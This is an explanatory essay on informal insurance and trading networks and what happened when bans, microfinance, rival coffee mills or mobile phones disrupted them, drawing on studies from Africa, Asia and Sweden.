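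The gifts mattered because they showed each partner that the relationship continued. If food or water ran out, or people quarrelled, a family could move to a partner's camp and stay as long as it needed to. In the early 1970s, the average adult had 16 partners within about 200 kilometres, and 93 percent of recorded extended visits were to hxaro partners. People spent 3.3 months of the year in their partners' camps by one of Wiessner's estimates, and 4.4 by another. Wiessner and Huang (2022), in *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks*, quote Tci!xo N!a, who said in 1974 that the giver of a fine gift "will see me through hard times."

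The Ju/'hoansi sometimes kept partners they knew would never be much use to them, "because useless people often have good children," as one of them explained. Children inherited close to half of all partnerships, so it could still make sense to give a string of beads to a partner who had given nothing for twenty years. An AI system that ranked partners by what they had given so far would have recommended dropping him.

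Maasai herders in East Africa have a similar relationship called *osotua*, which means "umbilical cord." A herder asks his partner for animals only when he needs them, and the partner gives them without keeping an account. The Maasai also have ordinary debts, called *esile*, which the borrower must repay.

Suppose a herder needs 60 cattle to support his family, and disease leaves him with 50. His partner has 110 and gives him 10. The next year drought reduces his herd to 45, and he asks for 15 more. If the first 10 were a debt, the partner could refuse until he got them back, and the herder might have to give up herding. Under osotua the partner gives him the 15 and still has 85. A record of these transfers would show the partner giving 25 cattle and receiving none, but he can make the same request if disease reaches his own herd.

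In *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, Aktipis, De Aguiar and colleagues compared osotua with esile in computer simulations of paired herders, and osotua did better when conditions were volatile. Their earlier simulations had shown that herds survived better with osotua than with no transfers, or with transfers made at similar rates without the osotua rules. The benefit therefore came from giving at the right time as well as from giving.

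These results show how the rules work when herders follow them, as simulated herders always do. A real herder might ask for cattle he doesn't need, or hide some of his own before a partner comes to ask. The simulations give a good reason why people in a volatile place might prefer not to keep accounts, but they do not measure how many Maasai herds osotua has saved.

Sharing can also have little to do with insurance. Hunters in many societies share the meat of large animals. *Hadza meat sharing* found that sharing among the Hadza, who hunt in Tanzania, did not fit the idea that each hunter gives meat away so that others will feed him when he has none. Before crediting a custom with insuring people, a reviewer needs to check that those who give do get help later.

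### When everyone has a bad year

The two households' incomes in the first example varied independently. If their good and bad years always coincided, sharing would gain them nothing, and the equivalent sure income would stay at 63.2. If the correlation between their incomes were 0.5, it would be 64.9, and they would lose about half of the gain from sharing.

Equal sharing can even do harm when there is too little for everyone. Suppose each family needs 75 to get through the year, and a family on its own falls short half the time. If two families share equally, they have enough only when both have a good year, which happens a quarter of the time. When only one has a good year, both fall short, although that family could have managed alone.

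The farms in Scania had the same weakness. Nyström separated the three years between 1810 and 1841 in which harvests failed across the province from all the others:

| Share of farms with a disastrous harvest | Open fields | Enclosed land |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 1811, 1826 and 1837 | 46.8% | 36.8% |

In ordinary years, scattering their strips protected farmers about as well as McCloskey had thought. But drought in 1811 and 1826 and a late, cold spring in 1837 hurt crops everywhere, so a farmer gained little from having one strip on the ridge and another in the hollow. Enclosed farms did better in all three years, possibly because their owners lived close to their land and could respond faster. Three years are not much evidence for that difference, but they account for over 60 percent of open-field disasters in the period, so most of the danger was of a kind that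 scattering could not prevent.

Townsend's test does not detect this weakness because it compares each household with its own village. If a drought halved everyone's food, each household's consumption would fall in line with the village average, so the village would pass the test even though its people were starving. Protection against a regional drought has to come from outside the region. Hxaro partners 200 kilometres away could sometimes provide it, and a national government or an insurance company can spread the loss over a much larger area. For this kind of risk, formal relief may provide help that neighbours cannot, without replacing anything they already do well.

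### When a lucky member can leave

Even when luck differs between households, the lucky one has to be willing to pay. If one household earns 100 and the other 40, the lucky one must hand over 30 to equalize their incomes, and no court will make it pay. Economists call this problem limited commitment.

The condition for an honest trading agent applies here too. Assuming that a household that refuses to pay once must manage alone from then on, it keeps sharing if its patience, δ, is at least g/(g + v), where g is what it gains by refusing this year and v is what sharing is worth to it in each later year. In logarithms, g is ln 100 − ln 70, or 0.357, and v is ln 66.5 − ln 63.2, or 0.051, so the household pays if its δ is at least 0.88.

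Now suppose a household that leaves can move to town, where its prospects are as good as a sure 65. That is worse than sharing, which is worth 66.5, but better than farming alone. The value of sharing, v, falls to 0.023, and the threshold rises to 0.94. A household with a δ of 0.9 used to pay its 30, but now it will keep the money and leave the first time it has a good year and its neighbour has a bad one. After that, neither household can expect anything better than 65. The option of moving to town has made the future worse for both of them, even though both would have preferred a lasting sharing arrangement.

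Leaving can still be the better choice. If town offered prospects worth 70, a household would gain by leaving, however patient it was, and an insurance network that kept its members from taking such jobs would harm them.

Households that cannot rely on each other for 30 may still share a smaller amount. With a δ of 0.8 and no job in town, the lucky household would refuse to give 30 but would give 10, which raises the equivalent sure income from 63.2 to 65.1. Limited commitment could therefore explain why Townsend and Udry found substantial but incomplete insurance. Households' ignorance of each other's harvests could also explain it, because a household can give less by pretending that its harvest was poor.

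Among the Ju/'hoansi, exchange networks shrank as people gained other ways to support themselves. Wiessner and Huang compared what people owned in 1974 and in 2018, and how they had acquired it. In 1974, 69 percent of people's possessions were hxaro gifts. By 2018 people bought much more and gave much less, and their networks had become narrower. The state by then paid an old-age pension of about $70 to $80 a month, which did not depend on having hxaro partners.

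Wiessner and Huang explain the change partly by how much the giver loses. A hunter who kills a large animal has more meat than his family can eat before it spoils, so he loses little by sharing it. A person who gives away cash loses its full value, and can avoid being asked by hiding it. Families spent much of their cash on bedding, clothing and kitchenware, which made life in a harsh climate more comfortable.

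Other things changed besides cash. The 1974 figures come from Botswana and the later ones from Namibia, where the Ju/'hoansi had lost over two-thirds of their traditional land and settled in permanent villages. With less wild food to travel to, people may have had less use for distant partners, whether or not they had money. People still share meals with their neighbours, but neighbours tend to run short at the same time, and serious hunger returns in some seasons.

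## What followed when governments banned traders and closed markets

The Ju/'hoansi exchange networks shrank gradually, as people found other ways to get by. Governments have also ended trading arrangements suddenly, by order, which makes it easier to see what those arrangements had been doing. AI played no part in the four decisions discussed here. By far the strongest evidence comes from Bangladesh's 2011 ban on a group of edible-oil traders, because economists could compare the price of the oil with the prices of goods the ban did not cover. The next strongest comes from China's closure of rural markets in 1958, for which researchers have counts of markets and thousands of prosecution files, but the closure coincided with a famine. The evidence on the demolition of Makola market in Accra in 1979 comes mainly from scholars who knew Ghana's traders, and the evidence on Uganda's expulsion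 of its Asian traders in 1972 comes mainly from the national statistics of a collapsing economy.

### The traders who never handled the oil

Bangladesh imports crude palm oil from Malaysia and Indonesia. Emran, Mookherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Credit Rationing and Pass-Through in Supply Chains*, describe four layers of firms between the port and the kitchen: nine refiners, about 300 delivery order traders, more than 7,000 wholesalers, and the retailers. A typical sale went like this:

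1. A trader paid a refiner for a delivery order, a document entitling whoever held it to a fixed quantity of refined oil, usually after two weeks.
2. The trader sold the order to a wholesaler, for cash or on credit.
3. The wholesaler took the order to the refinery and collected the oil.
4. If he had bought on credit, he paid the trader after selling the oil.

The trader never stored or moved any oil. He appeared to make his living by buying a piece of paper, waiting, and selling it for more. When cooking oil became expensive after 2008, the government and the press accused a few big traders of manipulating the market. A law passed in March 2011 abolished delivery orders, effective June 21. Refiners appointed 7,388 dealers to buy from them directly. Each could buy only a limited amount, so that the old traders could not return as dealers and keep buying in bulk.

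The government's policy had support in economic theory. When firms at several layers of a supply chain have market power, each layer adds a margin to a price that already includes the margins of the layers above. Economists call this double marginalization, and it implies that removing a layer should lower the price and increase pass-through, the share of a change in import costs that reaches buyers.

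In the simplest version of the study's model, a layer of N equal firms passes on N/(N + 1) of a change in its costs, so nine refiners pass on 0.9. If four big traders controlled the next layer, they would pass on 0.8, and a 10-taka rise in the import cost would add 10 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 7.2 taka, to the wholesale price, ignoring interest. Without the traders, it would add 9 taka. But if all 300 traders competed equally, they would pass on 300/301, and removing them would change almost nothing. Even in the standard theory, the benefit of the ban depended on how far a few traders dominated the rest.

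### What happened to the price

Emran and colleagues compared the price of palm oil with the prices of wheat and lentils, which the ban did not cover. Bangladesh also imports both, and they cost about as much to store and transport as palm oil. If palm oil had risen by 12 taka after the ban while the other two rose by 3, the researchers would have attributed the extra 9 to the ban. Their actual calculation used daily prices and allowed for import costs, the season, the price of diesel and the higher food prices of Ramadan.

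In the first nine months of the ban, the wholesale price of palm oil was 9.29 taka (11.34 percent) higher than it would otherwise have been. Retail prices rose by a similar amount. After nine months the economists found no clear effect, which makes sense because the ban was failing by then.

The pass-through of import costs to wholesale prices also fell. In the main estimates, a 10-taka rise in the import cost added about 7.8 taka to the wholesale price before the ban and 2.6 taka after it. World prices were falling for much of this period, so buyers in Bangladesh benefited less from the decline.

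To check the method, the economists repeated the analysis using false, earlier start dates for the ban, and they also compared lentils with wheat as if one of them had been banned. They found no effect on pass-through in either test. But because there was only one ban, they cannot rule out some other event in late 2011 that affected palm oil but not wheat or lentils, even with more than a thousand daily prices.

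The price rise is also better established than the size of the fall in pass-through. In a separate test that used only data from before the ban, wholesale prices rose by just 1.4 taka for every 10-taka rise in import prices when import prices were high, compared with 8.3 taka when they were low. The other estimate for periods of high import prices before the ban was 7.8 taka. The 1.4 and 7.8 estimates cover different periods and use different controls, so it is hard to know how much pass-through there was before the ban.

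### The missing loans

Prices most likely rose because the traders had been lending to wholesalers. A 2013 survey, after the old system had returned, found that 32 percent of the oil they sold to wholesalers was on credit, without collateral. Over 80 percent of wholesalers used this credit at least once a year. Without the traders, wholesalers had to turn to banks, which often would not lend them enough.

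In the study's model, a wholesaler repays a loan only if defaulting would cost him at least as much as he owes. Suppose defaulting on a trader would cost him 1,000 and defaulting on a bank 600. If a drum of oil costs 100, he can get credit for ten drums from the trader but only six from the bank. When thousands of wholesalers borrow from banks instead of traders, less oil reaches the shops and its price rises.

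The same limit explains why pass-through might fall. If the price of a drum rises to 110, the trader's customer can buy 9.1 drums, 0.9 fewer than before, and the bank's customer can buy 5.5, only about 0.5 fewer. Supply therefore responds less to import costs when credit is tight, and so do shop prices.

Defaulting on a trader had worse consequences because traders, like the cattle landlords of Ibadan, shared information about debts and could shut a defaulter out of the trade. Emran and colleagues also mention seizure of assets and threats of violence. They think the traders had cheap money to lend partly because some of it came from tax evasion and its owners could not put it in a bank. A government could reasonably want to stop such practices while keeping the loans.

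Interest rates on bank loans happened to rise by about two percentage points in the same period. The economists subtracted the most this could have added to the price and attributed the remaining 9.4 percent increase to lost credit. Because this figure is a remainder, it would include any other effect of the ban.

A second calculation gives a similar figure. In 2016 the researchers questioned 50 wholesalers who had bought on credit before the ban, and found that their purchases had fallen by 45 percent. If purchases fell by as much across the third of the trade that ran on credit, total supply fell by about 15 percent. An older study of demand for edible oil in Bangladesh suggests that such a fall would raise the price by about 13 percent. The wholesalers were recalling events from five years earlier, so their answers are not precise evidence, but two refiners also cut their imports of crude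 oil by 39 percent between 2010 and 2011.

Other explanations fit the facts less well. If the nine refiners had used the ban to raise their own margins, they should have welcomed it, but they complained and eventually undermined it. If the limits on dealers' purchases had caused the shortage, dealers would have bought all they were allowed to, but many left oil uncollected while the refiners' stocks piled up.

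The study cannot show whether the ban reduced speculation, one of the government's stated aims. Traders had bought and sold delivery orders among themselves mainly when world prices were rising. Prices fell after the ban, leaving almost none of this trading for it to stop.

### How the traders came back

The refiners could not simply take over the lending, because the traders had spent decades learning which wholesalers would repay. City Group, one of the largest refiners, stopped requiring security deposits from its new dealers because so many could not raise the money. About six months into the ban, refiners with unsold oil went back to some of the big traders. The government made little effort to stop them, and within about a year the old system was working again.

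Delivery order traders were still operating in Bangladesh in November 2025, fourteen years after the ban. That month the commerce adviser, Sk Bashir Uddin, met them at his ministry and asked for their help in stabilizing the market, according to UNB's *Raiding retailers won't help, real culprits must be caught* (2025). He said that mill owners, the traders or both might be responsible for the instability, but he called for regulatory oversight of the whole supply chain rather than a ban. The traders complained that the mills delivered late.

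The ban was easy to reverse because the traders still had their money and their knowledge of the wholesalers, and the refiners wanted them back. A ban that lasted ten years might have been much harder to undo. Traders would have retired or moved into other businesses, and their knowledge of which wholesalers were reliable would have been out of date. The reversal also did not compensate the households that had paid more for oil during the ban.

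An AI system reviewing this supply chain could easily have recommended the same ban. The delivery orders would show 300 firms taking a margin without refining, storing or carrying anything, but not why a wholesaler with no collateral could get oil two weeks before paying. If the system also had the payment dates, it could work out that the traders were lending, and then try to identify who would lend in their place.

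### China closes its markets

The Chinese government began replacing private traders several years before it closed the markets. *Marketing and Social Structure in Rural China, Part III* (Skinner 1965) describes new state trading companies in the larger towns and new supply and marketing cooperatives in the countryside. The state companies mostly competed with private firms until November 1953, when they began to acquire monopolies in important goods.

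*Unplanned and Unauthorized Prosperity under the Planned Economy* (Tang, 2023) reports that cooperatives in Hechuan, a county in Sichuan, had 132 shops in 1953 and 489 by 1957. In 1956 the state nationalized 84 percent of the county's remaining private merchants in rural trade. By the time the government closed markets in 1958, during Mao's Great Leap Forward, the cooperatives were supposed to be able to buy whatever peasants sold and sell them whatever they needed. Early in 1959 the official in charge of regulating commerce declared that free markets "fundamentally no longer exist."

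The cooperatives proved expensive. A Chinese writer admitted in 1956 that opening branch stores had "inevitably increased costs." The cooperatives also had to take up some of the work of the peddlers they had replaced. In January 1964 the state news agency reported that 80 percent of cooperative assistants in one county in Shanxi were carrying goods out to the countryside to sell.

Nobody knows exactly how many markets closed. A 1961 article in a Party journal gave a total of 40,000 markets, with no date or source for the figure. Skinner (1985), in *Rural Marketing in China*, took this to be a round figure for the period before the Great Leap. He considered another count of 36,710, probably for 1956, too low. Official statistics cited by Rozelle and colleagues show 33,000 markets in 1978. The drop from 40,000 to 33,000 must understate the closures, because the government had allowed many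 markets to reopen during those twenty years.

### Markets and the famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in rural China during the famine of 1959 to 1961. A major study of its causes, published in 1984 by Basil Ashton and three colleagues, did not mention the closure of rural markets. Skinner thought this omission strange, though he considered the study otherwise balanced.

He had good reason to think the closures mattered. *Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* finds that the countryside as a whole kept enough food that sharing it more evenly would have prevented a severe famine. Death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. The article attributes this pattern to the state's grain quotas, which took a larger share from productive regions and did not adjust when harvests fell short. If some villages had grain to spare while others starved,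 trade between them could have saved lives.

But the state had taken control of the grain trade by 1954, so the closures of 1958 did not end a free market in grain. They did stop people from selling vegetables, poultry or cloth to raise money for food. In the same years the state also moved peasants into huge communes and demanded grain they did not have. Skinner was right that a study of the famine should have considered the closures, but nobody has measured how many deaths they caused.

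The government's response suggests officials expected markets to help. Feng's *Fighting Speculation* describes how the Party reopened free markets in 1960 to relieve the famine and weaken the black markets, where prices were very high. Once supplies improved, the Party turned against "speculation" again. Some markets stayed closed until 1962, according to Skinner.

One reopened market in the north-eastern province of Liaoning had traditionally met three times every ten days. In 1961 the authorities cut this to two during the busy farming season so that peasants would spend more time in the fields, and the *People's Daily* reported the change with approval. The working time saved was easy to calculate, but the newspaper's readers had no way to calculate what peasants lost by having a third fewer chances to sell eggs or borrow money. A few months later, a Party journal warned officials that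 it was wrong to open and close markets "at will."

### Trade without marketplaces

People kept trading after the government closed the markets. *Gray Markets in the Great Leap* (2022) uses court records from Liangshan County, Shandong, to show that illegal trade helped famine survivors get food. Local officials were among those survivors, and some protected villagers who traded.

Illegal trade also continued long after the famine. In *Markets under Mao*, Frost and Li (2023) studied 2,690 prosecutions for "speculation and profiteering" in two localities in eastern China. Officials had marked such files for destruction in the 1980s, but many ended up in flea markets, where Frost bought them. Frost and Li estimate that underground trade was worth up to 15.5 percent of local service output, and that at least 13 million people across China faced prosecution during the Maoist period.

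Both figures rely heavily on extrapolation. The researchers estimated how much trade escaped detection, and calculated the national total by multiplying an estimated 8.4 million cases by the average number of people per case in their own files. Even if the true figures were half as large, millions of people would have risked punishment for trade that the cooperatives were supposed to have made unnecessary.

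The bans did make trade more expensive and less predictable. *The Second Economy of Rural China* (Chan and Unger, 1980) draws on emigrants' accounts of life in four Guangdong villages in the 1970s. People in poor villages sometimes had to buy grain on the black market at two or three times the price the state had paid them for theirs. In one village, families had kept 20 or 30 ducks each until a campaign in 1975 and 1976 limited each family to ten. After Mao's death, the new leaders encouraged the same private production again. A family deciding whether to raise more ducks had to guess both what the ducks would sell for and whether selling them would still be allowed.

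Tang points out that Skinner's 1965 article about these years relied mainly on published newspapers, which described what the authorities wanted to happen and seldom reported illegal trade. A reviewer who relied on the same newspapers, or an AI system trained on them, would have underestimated how much people still depended on private trade.

### Why China's markets returned so quickly

The number of rural markets rose from 33,000 in 1978 to 48,000 in 1983, more than Skinner's estimate for the years before the Great Leap. Older traders told Rozelle and colleagues that local officials let markets return to their old rotations almost as soon as the political mood changed. More than 80 percent of the markets in their survey dated from before 1949, including every one in Sichuan. Skinner found that a Hebei market that reopened in 1961 met on the same days of the lunar month listed for it in a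 county handbook of 1850.

The market schedule was fairly easy to restore because the towns and roads were still there, and people in their forties could remember which days their parents had gone to market. Underground trade had also preserved commercial skills, which Frost and Li think helps explain why private business grew so quickly after the reforms. If the state had stopped all private trade for twenty years, the recovery would probably have been slower.

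The survey overstates how fully the markets recovered. Rozelle and colleagues asked only about markets that people were using in the 1990s, so their figures leave out any that closed in 1958 and never reopened. The 80 percent is the share of those surviving markets that were old, so it doesn't show how many of the old markets survived. Reopening markets in 1962 also came too late for the people who had starved while they were closed.

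### The demolition of Makola

In June 1979 junior officers led by Jerry Rawlings seized power in Ghana, where prices were rising by more than 50 percent a year. The officers blamed traders, most of whom were women, for hoarding goods and overcharging. Soldiers forced traders to sell at official prices, and in August they demolished Makola No. 1, the best-known market in Accra.

The historian Claire Robertson, who had studied women traders in Accra, argued that the government had made them scapegoats for an economic crisis they did not cause. The state had printed money and kept official prices so low that farmers and importers had little reason to sell openly, and destroying a market changed neither policy.

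The anthropologist Gracia Clark was studying the central market in Kumasi, Ghana's second city, during the same campaign. Traders there belonged to groups organized by commodity, each led by a woman known as a queen, such as the yam queen. Clark found that the queens spent much of their time settling disputes, including quarrels over debts, although the public often assumed that they existed to fix prices. Wholesalers commonly supplied retailers on credit, so both benefited from a quick and trusted way to settle arguments about money. Clark also found that the queens represented traders to the authorities and organized contributions to members' funerals.

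When soldiers enforced the official prices, customers at first got bargains. Then farmers and traders stayed away, and food became scarce. This happened in Kumasi while the main market was still standing, so price controls could cause shortages without any demolition. In Accra the government enforced prices and demolished Makola market at the same time, in an economy already short of fuel, spare parts and imported goods, so the effect of losing the market cannot be separated from the effects of these other problems.

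Trade returned to the area, but not to the old site, which became a car park. Women went on selling in nearby streets and other markets, and part of the neighbourhood is still a major market called Makola. But traders who lost their stock in 1979 lost the capital they needed to start again, so neither the return of a busy market nor a count of its stalls ten years later would show that the same women had recovered.

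### Uganda without its Asian traders

In August 1972 Uganda's military ruler, Idi Amin, gave most of the country's Asians 90 days to leave, and tens of thousands went. Asians made up about 1 percent of the population but ran much of the country's trade and industry, from village shops to sugar estates. Many shopkeepers bought on credit from wholesalers in their own community and gave credit to African customers, so the expulsion removed the owners of firms and also broke up kinship trade networks. Amin's government gave many of the businesses to soldiers and political allies, who often had no experience running a business and no suppliers willing to trust them.

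By common estimates, Uganda's total output fell by about 5 percent between 1972 and 1975, and manufacturing output fell by about two-thirds between 1972 and 1979. By the mid-1980s, income per person was roughly 40 percent lower than at the start of the 1970s. These declines had many causes. Amin's government killed many thousands of people, world oil prices rose sharply in 1973, and a war with Tanzania and then a civil war followed. The loss of trade networks may account for only a small part of the decline. Even the part caused by the expulsion reflects the loss of managers, engineers and capital as well as credit and contacts, and the seizures gave other business owners a reason not to invest.

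Uganda's reversal took far longer than Bangladesh's or China's. Ugandan governments began returning property in the 1980s, and returns sped up in the 1990s under President Yoweri Museveni. Some families came back and rebuilt large firms, including the Madhvanis, who revived their sugar works at Kakira. Most of those expelled stayed in Britain, Canada, India or wherever else they had settled. The government could return a shop to its owner after twenty years, but by then his old customers were buying from someone else, and the cousin who used to supply him on credit might be running a business in Leicester.

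## What followed when lenders, phones and rival buyers arrived

An informal arrangement can shrink without any ban when people take up a new service and rely less on one another, an effect called crowding out. Researchers have measured this after microfinance lenders arrived in southern India and after coffee mills multiplied in Rwanda. Phones had better results for fishermen in Kerala and families in Kenya. None of these cases involved an AI reviewer, but they show how a new service can harm people who never use it and so don't appear in its records.

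### Fewer ties after microfinance

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people banks seldom serve. In 2006, one of them planned to start lending in 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. Economists surveyed all 75 before the lender arrived. By the end of 2010 the lender had reached 43 villages, and then a crisis in the industry stopped its expansion. The economists returned in 2012 to compare those 43 villages with the other 32.

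Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit*, report what happened to the ties among 16,476 households. They asked people about 12 kinds of dealings, such as whose houses they visited, who lent them rice or kerosene, whom they asked for advice and whom they prayed with. The researchers counted two households as linked if their members had any of these dealings with each other.

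At the start, the average household had links to about 11 percent of the others in its village. Links became rarer everywhere over the next six years, but they fell by an extra 11 percent in the microfinance villages. If microfinance had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 percent of the time (p = 0.077).

The lender chose which villages to enter, so they might have differed from the rest in ways that also affected friendships. A trial in the city of Hyderabad avoided this problem. Another lender picked 52 of 104 neighbourhoods at random to enter in 2006 and entered the others two years later. A government ordinance halted microfinance in all of them in 2010, but when researchers asked about ties in 2012, people in the early neighbourhoods still had 22 percent fewer links than people in the others (p = 0.062).

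Neither result meets the usual threshold of p below 0.05. But the researchers used the Karnataka results to choose what to test in Hyderabad before they looked at the Hyderabad network data. If the two studies are independent, a standard method of combining them gives a p-value of about 0.03. The Hyderabad data are cruder because nobody had surveyed ties before the lender arrived, and because the researchers had to estimate who knew whom from questions such as how many local households with five or more children a person knew.

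### The households that did not borrow

Only 18.5 percent of households in the Karnataka microfinance villages took out a loan. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that if every lost link had involved a borrower, borrowers would have lost 47 percent of their links, which seemed implausible. Some of the lost links must have been between households that had not borrowed.

To find out, the researchers needed to know which households would have borrowed in the villages the lender never reached. They trained a machine-learning model on data from the microfinance villages and used it to label every household as a likely or unlikely borrower. In Karnataka, they based these predictions on whether a household had a woman aged 18 to 57, which the lender required, and how close it was to the shopkeepers, teachers and other local leaders who had heard about the loans first.

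| Effect of microfinance in Karnataka, in percentage points | Chance that an existing tie survived | Chance that a new tie formed |
|---|---|---|
| Two unlikely borrowers | −5.8 | −2.3 |
| One likely, one unlikely | −4.9 | −1.6 |
| Two likely borrowers | −1.9 | −1.4 |

In the villages without microfinance, 48 percent of existing ties between unlikely borrowers survived, so a fall of 5.8 points is substantial (p = 0.002). It is less certain that unlikely borrowers lost more ties than likely ones. The p-value for that difference was 0.086, and it rose to 0.292 with controls for wealth, caste and position in the network. In Hyderabad, there was no clear difference between the groups. The safer conclusion is that unlikely borrowers lost at least as many ties as likely ones.

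The labels were also flawed because, in Karnataka, the model labelled a much smaller share of households as likely borrowers in the microfinance villages than in the others. A simpler model without this imbalance gave similar results.

People in Karnataka lost advice-giving ties about as often as they lost ties for lending money or goods, although a microfinance loan can't replace advice. Households there that were unlikely to take microfinance loans also borrowed about 560 rupees less from friends (p = 0.089) and 840 rupees less from self-help groups, in which women lend to one another (p = 0.029). Some of these households did take microfinance loans, but the average across all of them was only about 480 rupees. In Hyderabad, borrowing from friends did not change detectably, but borrowing from self-help groups fell.

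The clearest harm was to consumption smoothing, which the researchers could measure only in Hyderabad. When unlikely borrowers lost 100 rupees of income, they cut non-food spending by about 6 rupees in the neighbourhoods that got microfinance later and by about 13 rupees in those that got it early (p = 0.022). Likely borrowers were about equally protected in both.

Banerjee and colleagues do not claim that the lost ties explain all of this. Borrowers might have become less willing to help poor neighbours for other reasons. Nor do they conclude that governments should discourage microfinance. But a lender's books cover only its own customers, so an AI system that judged the lender from those books would miss most of the people who lost out.

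### An emptier tea shop

Microfinance caused even households with no interest in it to drift apart. This is puzzling if people simply choose their friends, because these households had more reason to stay close once their neighbours who borrowed became less useful to them. In Karnataka, groups of three friends who were all unlikely borrowers broke up at least as often as groups that included a likely borrower, so mutual friends who took loans and stopped bringing the others together don't seem to be the cause.

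Banerjee and colleagues propose that people keep up their ties by going to a common place, such as a town square or tea shop, without choosing whom they will find there. Their model works as follows:

1. Each household chooses how often to go, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Going takes time, but people enjoy the outing and value some of those they meet.
2. Two households meet with a probability equal to one's attendance times the other's. An old tie survives only if they meet, and a new one forms only if they meet and both want it.
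3. Microfinance gives likely borrowers less reason to go. They need their neighbours' loans less, or their weekly repayments leave them with less to lend.
4. Unlikely borrowers now have fewer useful people to meet, so they go less often too. Each absence gives everyone else less reason to go.

Suppose in one village an unlikely borrower's attendance equals 0.04, plus 0.5 times the attendance of the other unlikely borrowers, plus 0.6 times that of the likely ones. If likely borrowers' attendance is 0.6, unlikely borrowers' attendance settles at 0.8. After the lender arrives, likely borrowers cut their attendance to 0.5, and unlikely borrowers' attendance settles at 0.68. The chance that a tie between two unlikely borrowers survives falls from 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) to 46 percent. For two likely borrowers, it falls from 36 to 25 percent.

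The two unlikely borrowers could still do as much for each other as before, but they meet less often. In this example they lose more, in percentage points, because they depend heavily on meeting likely borrowers. With other numbers they would lose less.

The researchers built the model to explain the Karnataka results, so its fit with those results is weak evidence for it. They developed it before analysing the Hyderabad data, so the match there is stronger evidence, but nobody counted visits to tea shops in either place. The model resembles what Skinner saw in Sichuan, where villagers stopped at a teahouse on market day and sat with whoever was there. Under the model, a new service should do less damage where people can easily arrange to meet the friends they want to see.

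Formal finance does not always weaken ties. Banerjee and colleagues cite a trial in Nepal in which people who received savings accounts were less likely to lose ties and more likely to form new ones with people who had no account. Another study they cite found that savings accounts in Kenya increased transfers between people. This may be because people with savings have more to lend.

### One more coffee mill in Rwanda

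In Rwanda, the newcomers were rival buyers. Around 350,000 small farmers grew coffee there in 2012, and the country had 214 mills that bought it. Coffee cherries begin to rot within hours of picking, so a farmer has to sell them to a nearby mill or process them at home. A mill paid about 200 Rwandan francs for a kilo of cherries, while a kilo processed at home brought in only about 140 and required the farmer's own labor.

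Farmers still processed some of their coffee at home because dried coffee keeps, so they could sell it months later when they needed cash. Saving this way cost them about 30 percent of the price. A mill could offer a better way to save by taking the cherries at harvest and paying part of the money later, if farmers trusted it to pay.

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020), in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, measured this and two other services that no court would enforce. They asked each mill's manager and about five nearby farmers whether:

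- the mill gave farmers fertilizer, other supplies or loans before the harvest;
- farmers handed over cherries at harvest and received a "second payment" afterwards;
- the mill helped farmers with loans at other times, for example to pay school fees.

They combined the answers into an index of relational contracts. About 80 percent of farmers expected a second payment, but in a later survey, a third of those who had received second payments said a mill had at some point failed to make one.

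Comparing mills that had many rivals with mills that had few would be misleading, because the best coffee areas might attract more mills and also have richer farmers who need loans less. The researchers therefore needed something that affected the number of rivals but had nothing to do with the farmers. They used a plan that engineers had drawn up in the early 2000s and nobody had carried out. The engineers had proposed putting mills outside protected land, in sectors (administrative areas of about 50 square kilometres) with at least 30,000 coffee trees, within a kilometre of a road, and within 3 kilometres of a spring and 10 to 30 metres below it.

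The researchers built on these criteria to score every square kilometre of Rwanda for how likely a mill was to open there. They then compared mills whose surroundings were equally suitable within 5 kilometres. Some of these mills happened to have better sites in the ring between 5 and 10 kilometres away, so they had more rivals. The method would fail if good sites in the ring also brought farmers better jobs or banks, but a 2019 survey found no sign of that.

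One more rival within 10 kilometres lowered the index by 0.28 standard deviations, and all three services declined. Mills received less coffee, and less regularly, so managers more often had too many or too few workers on a given day. Processing costs per kilo rose by about 7 percent. Coffee quality also fell, mainly in aspects that depend on how farmers tend and pick the crop.

Farmers received only about 1 percent more for their cherries. They sold a smaller share of their crop to mills and processed more of it at home, often saying they did so to save. Their revenue from coffee fell by about 8 percent (p < 0.10), and they were less satisfied with their work.

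A higher price can leave a farmer worse off. Suppose she used to sell 100 kilos of cherries to a mill at 200 francs a kilo. A new mill opens and the price rises to 202, but she no longer trusts any mill to hold money for her, so she processes 20 kilos at home, which bring in only 140 francs a kilo. She now earns 80 × 202 + 20 × 140 = 18,960 francs instead of 20,000. A reviewer who looked only at the number of buyers and the price of cherries would count the new mill as a success.

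A new mill can hurt these arrangements by tempting a farmer who took fertilizer from one mill to sell her cherries to another, as in the honesty condition for trading agents. It can also cut the first mill's profits, which makes that mill less likely to survive to keep its promises. To separate the two effects, Macchiavello and Morjaria divided the land around each mill into quarters. A rival in a farmer's own quarter lowered her index by 0.34 standard deviations, and a rival in another quarter, where she was unlikely to sell, lowered it by 0.22. The difference is only suggestive (p = 0.09), but the result for distant rivals resembles what happened in the Indian villages, where the newcomer also harmed people who had no dealings with it.

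The study estimates the effect of adding another rival when the average mill already had six or seven, so these results do not mean that farmers would be better off with a single buyer. *The dangers of emerging-market competition* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2021), a summary of the research, suggests enforcing contracts between mills and farmers, as Costa Rica's coffee institute already does, rather than limiting the number of mills. It warns that partial enforcement could itself undermine relationships that work.

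### Phones and sardines in Kerala

On the morning of January 14, 1997, 11 fishing boats at Badagara, on the coast of Kerala, India, found no buyers for their sardines and dumped them in the sea. At two beaches within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to go home without enough fish, and the price was almost 10 rupees a kilo. Fishermen at sea could not know this. The markets closed at about eight in the morning, so a boat could usually visit only one of them.

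Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, followed 300 fishing units at 15 beach markets from 1996 to 2001. Mobile phone service reached three stretches of the coast in turn, in 1997, 1998 and 2000. Before it arrived, every unit sold its catch at its local market. Afterwards, 30 to 40 percent sold elsewhere on a given day. In the first area to get phones, the average gap between the highest and lowest prices fell from 7.60 rupees a kilo to 1.86. The share of units that failed to sell their catch on an average day fell from between 5 and 8 percent to zero. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent, while consumers paid about 4 percent less.

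These results are persuasive because prices converged in each area soon after phones arrived there, and changed little in areas that did not yet have them. Boats without phones gained too, because boats with phones took their fish elsewhere when the local catch was large.

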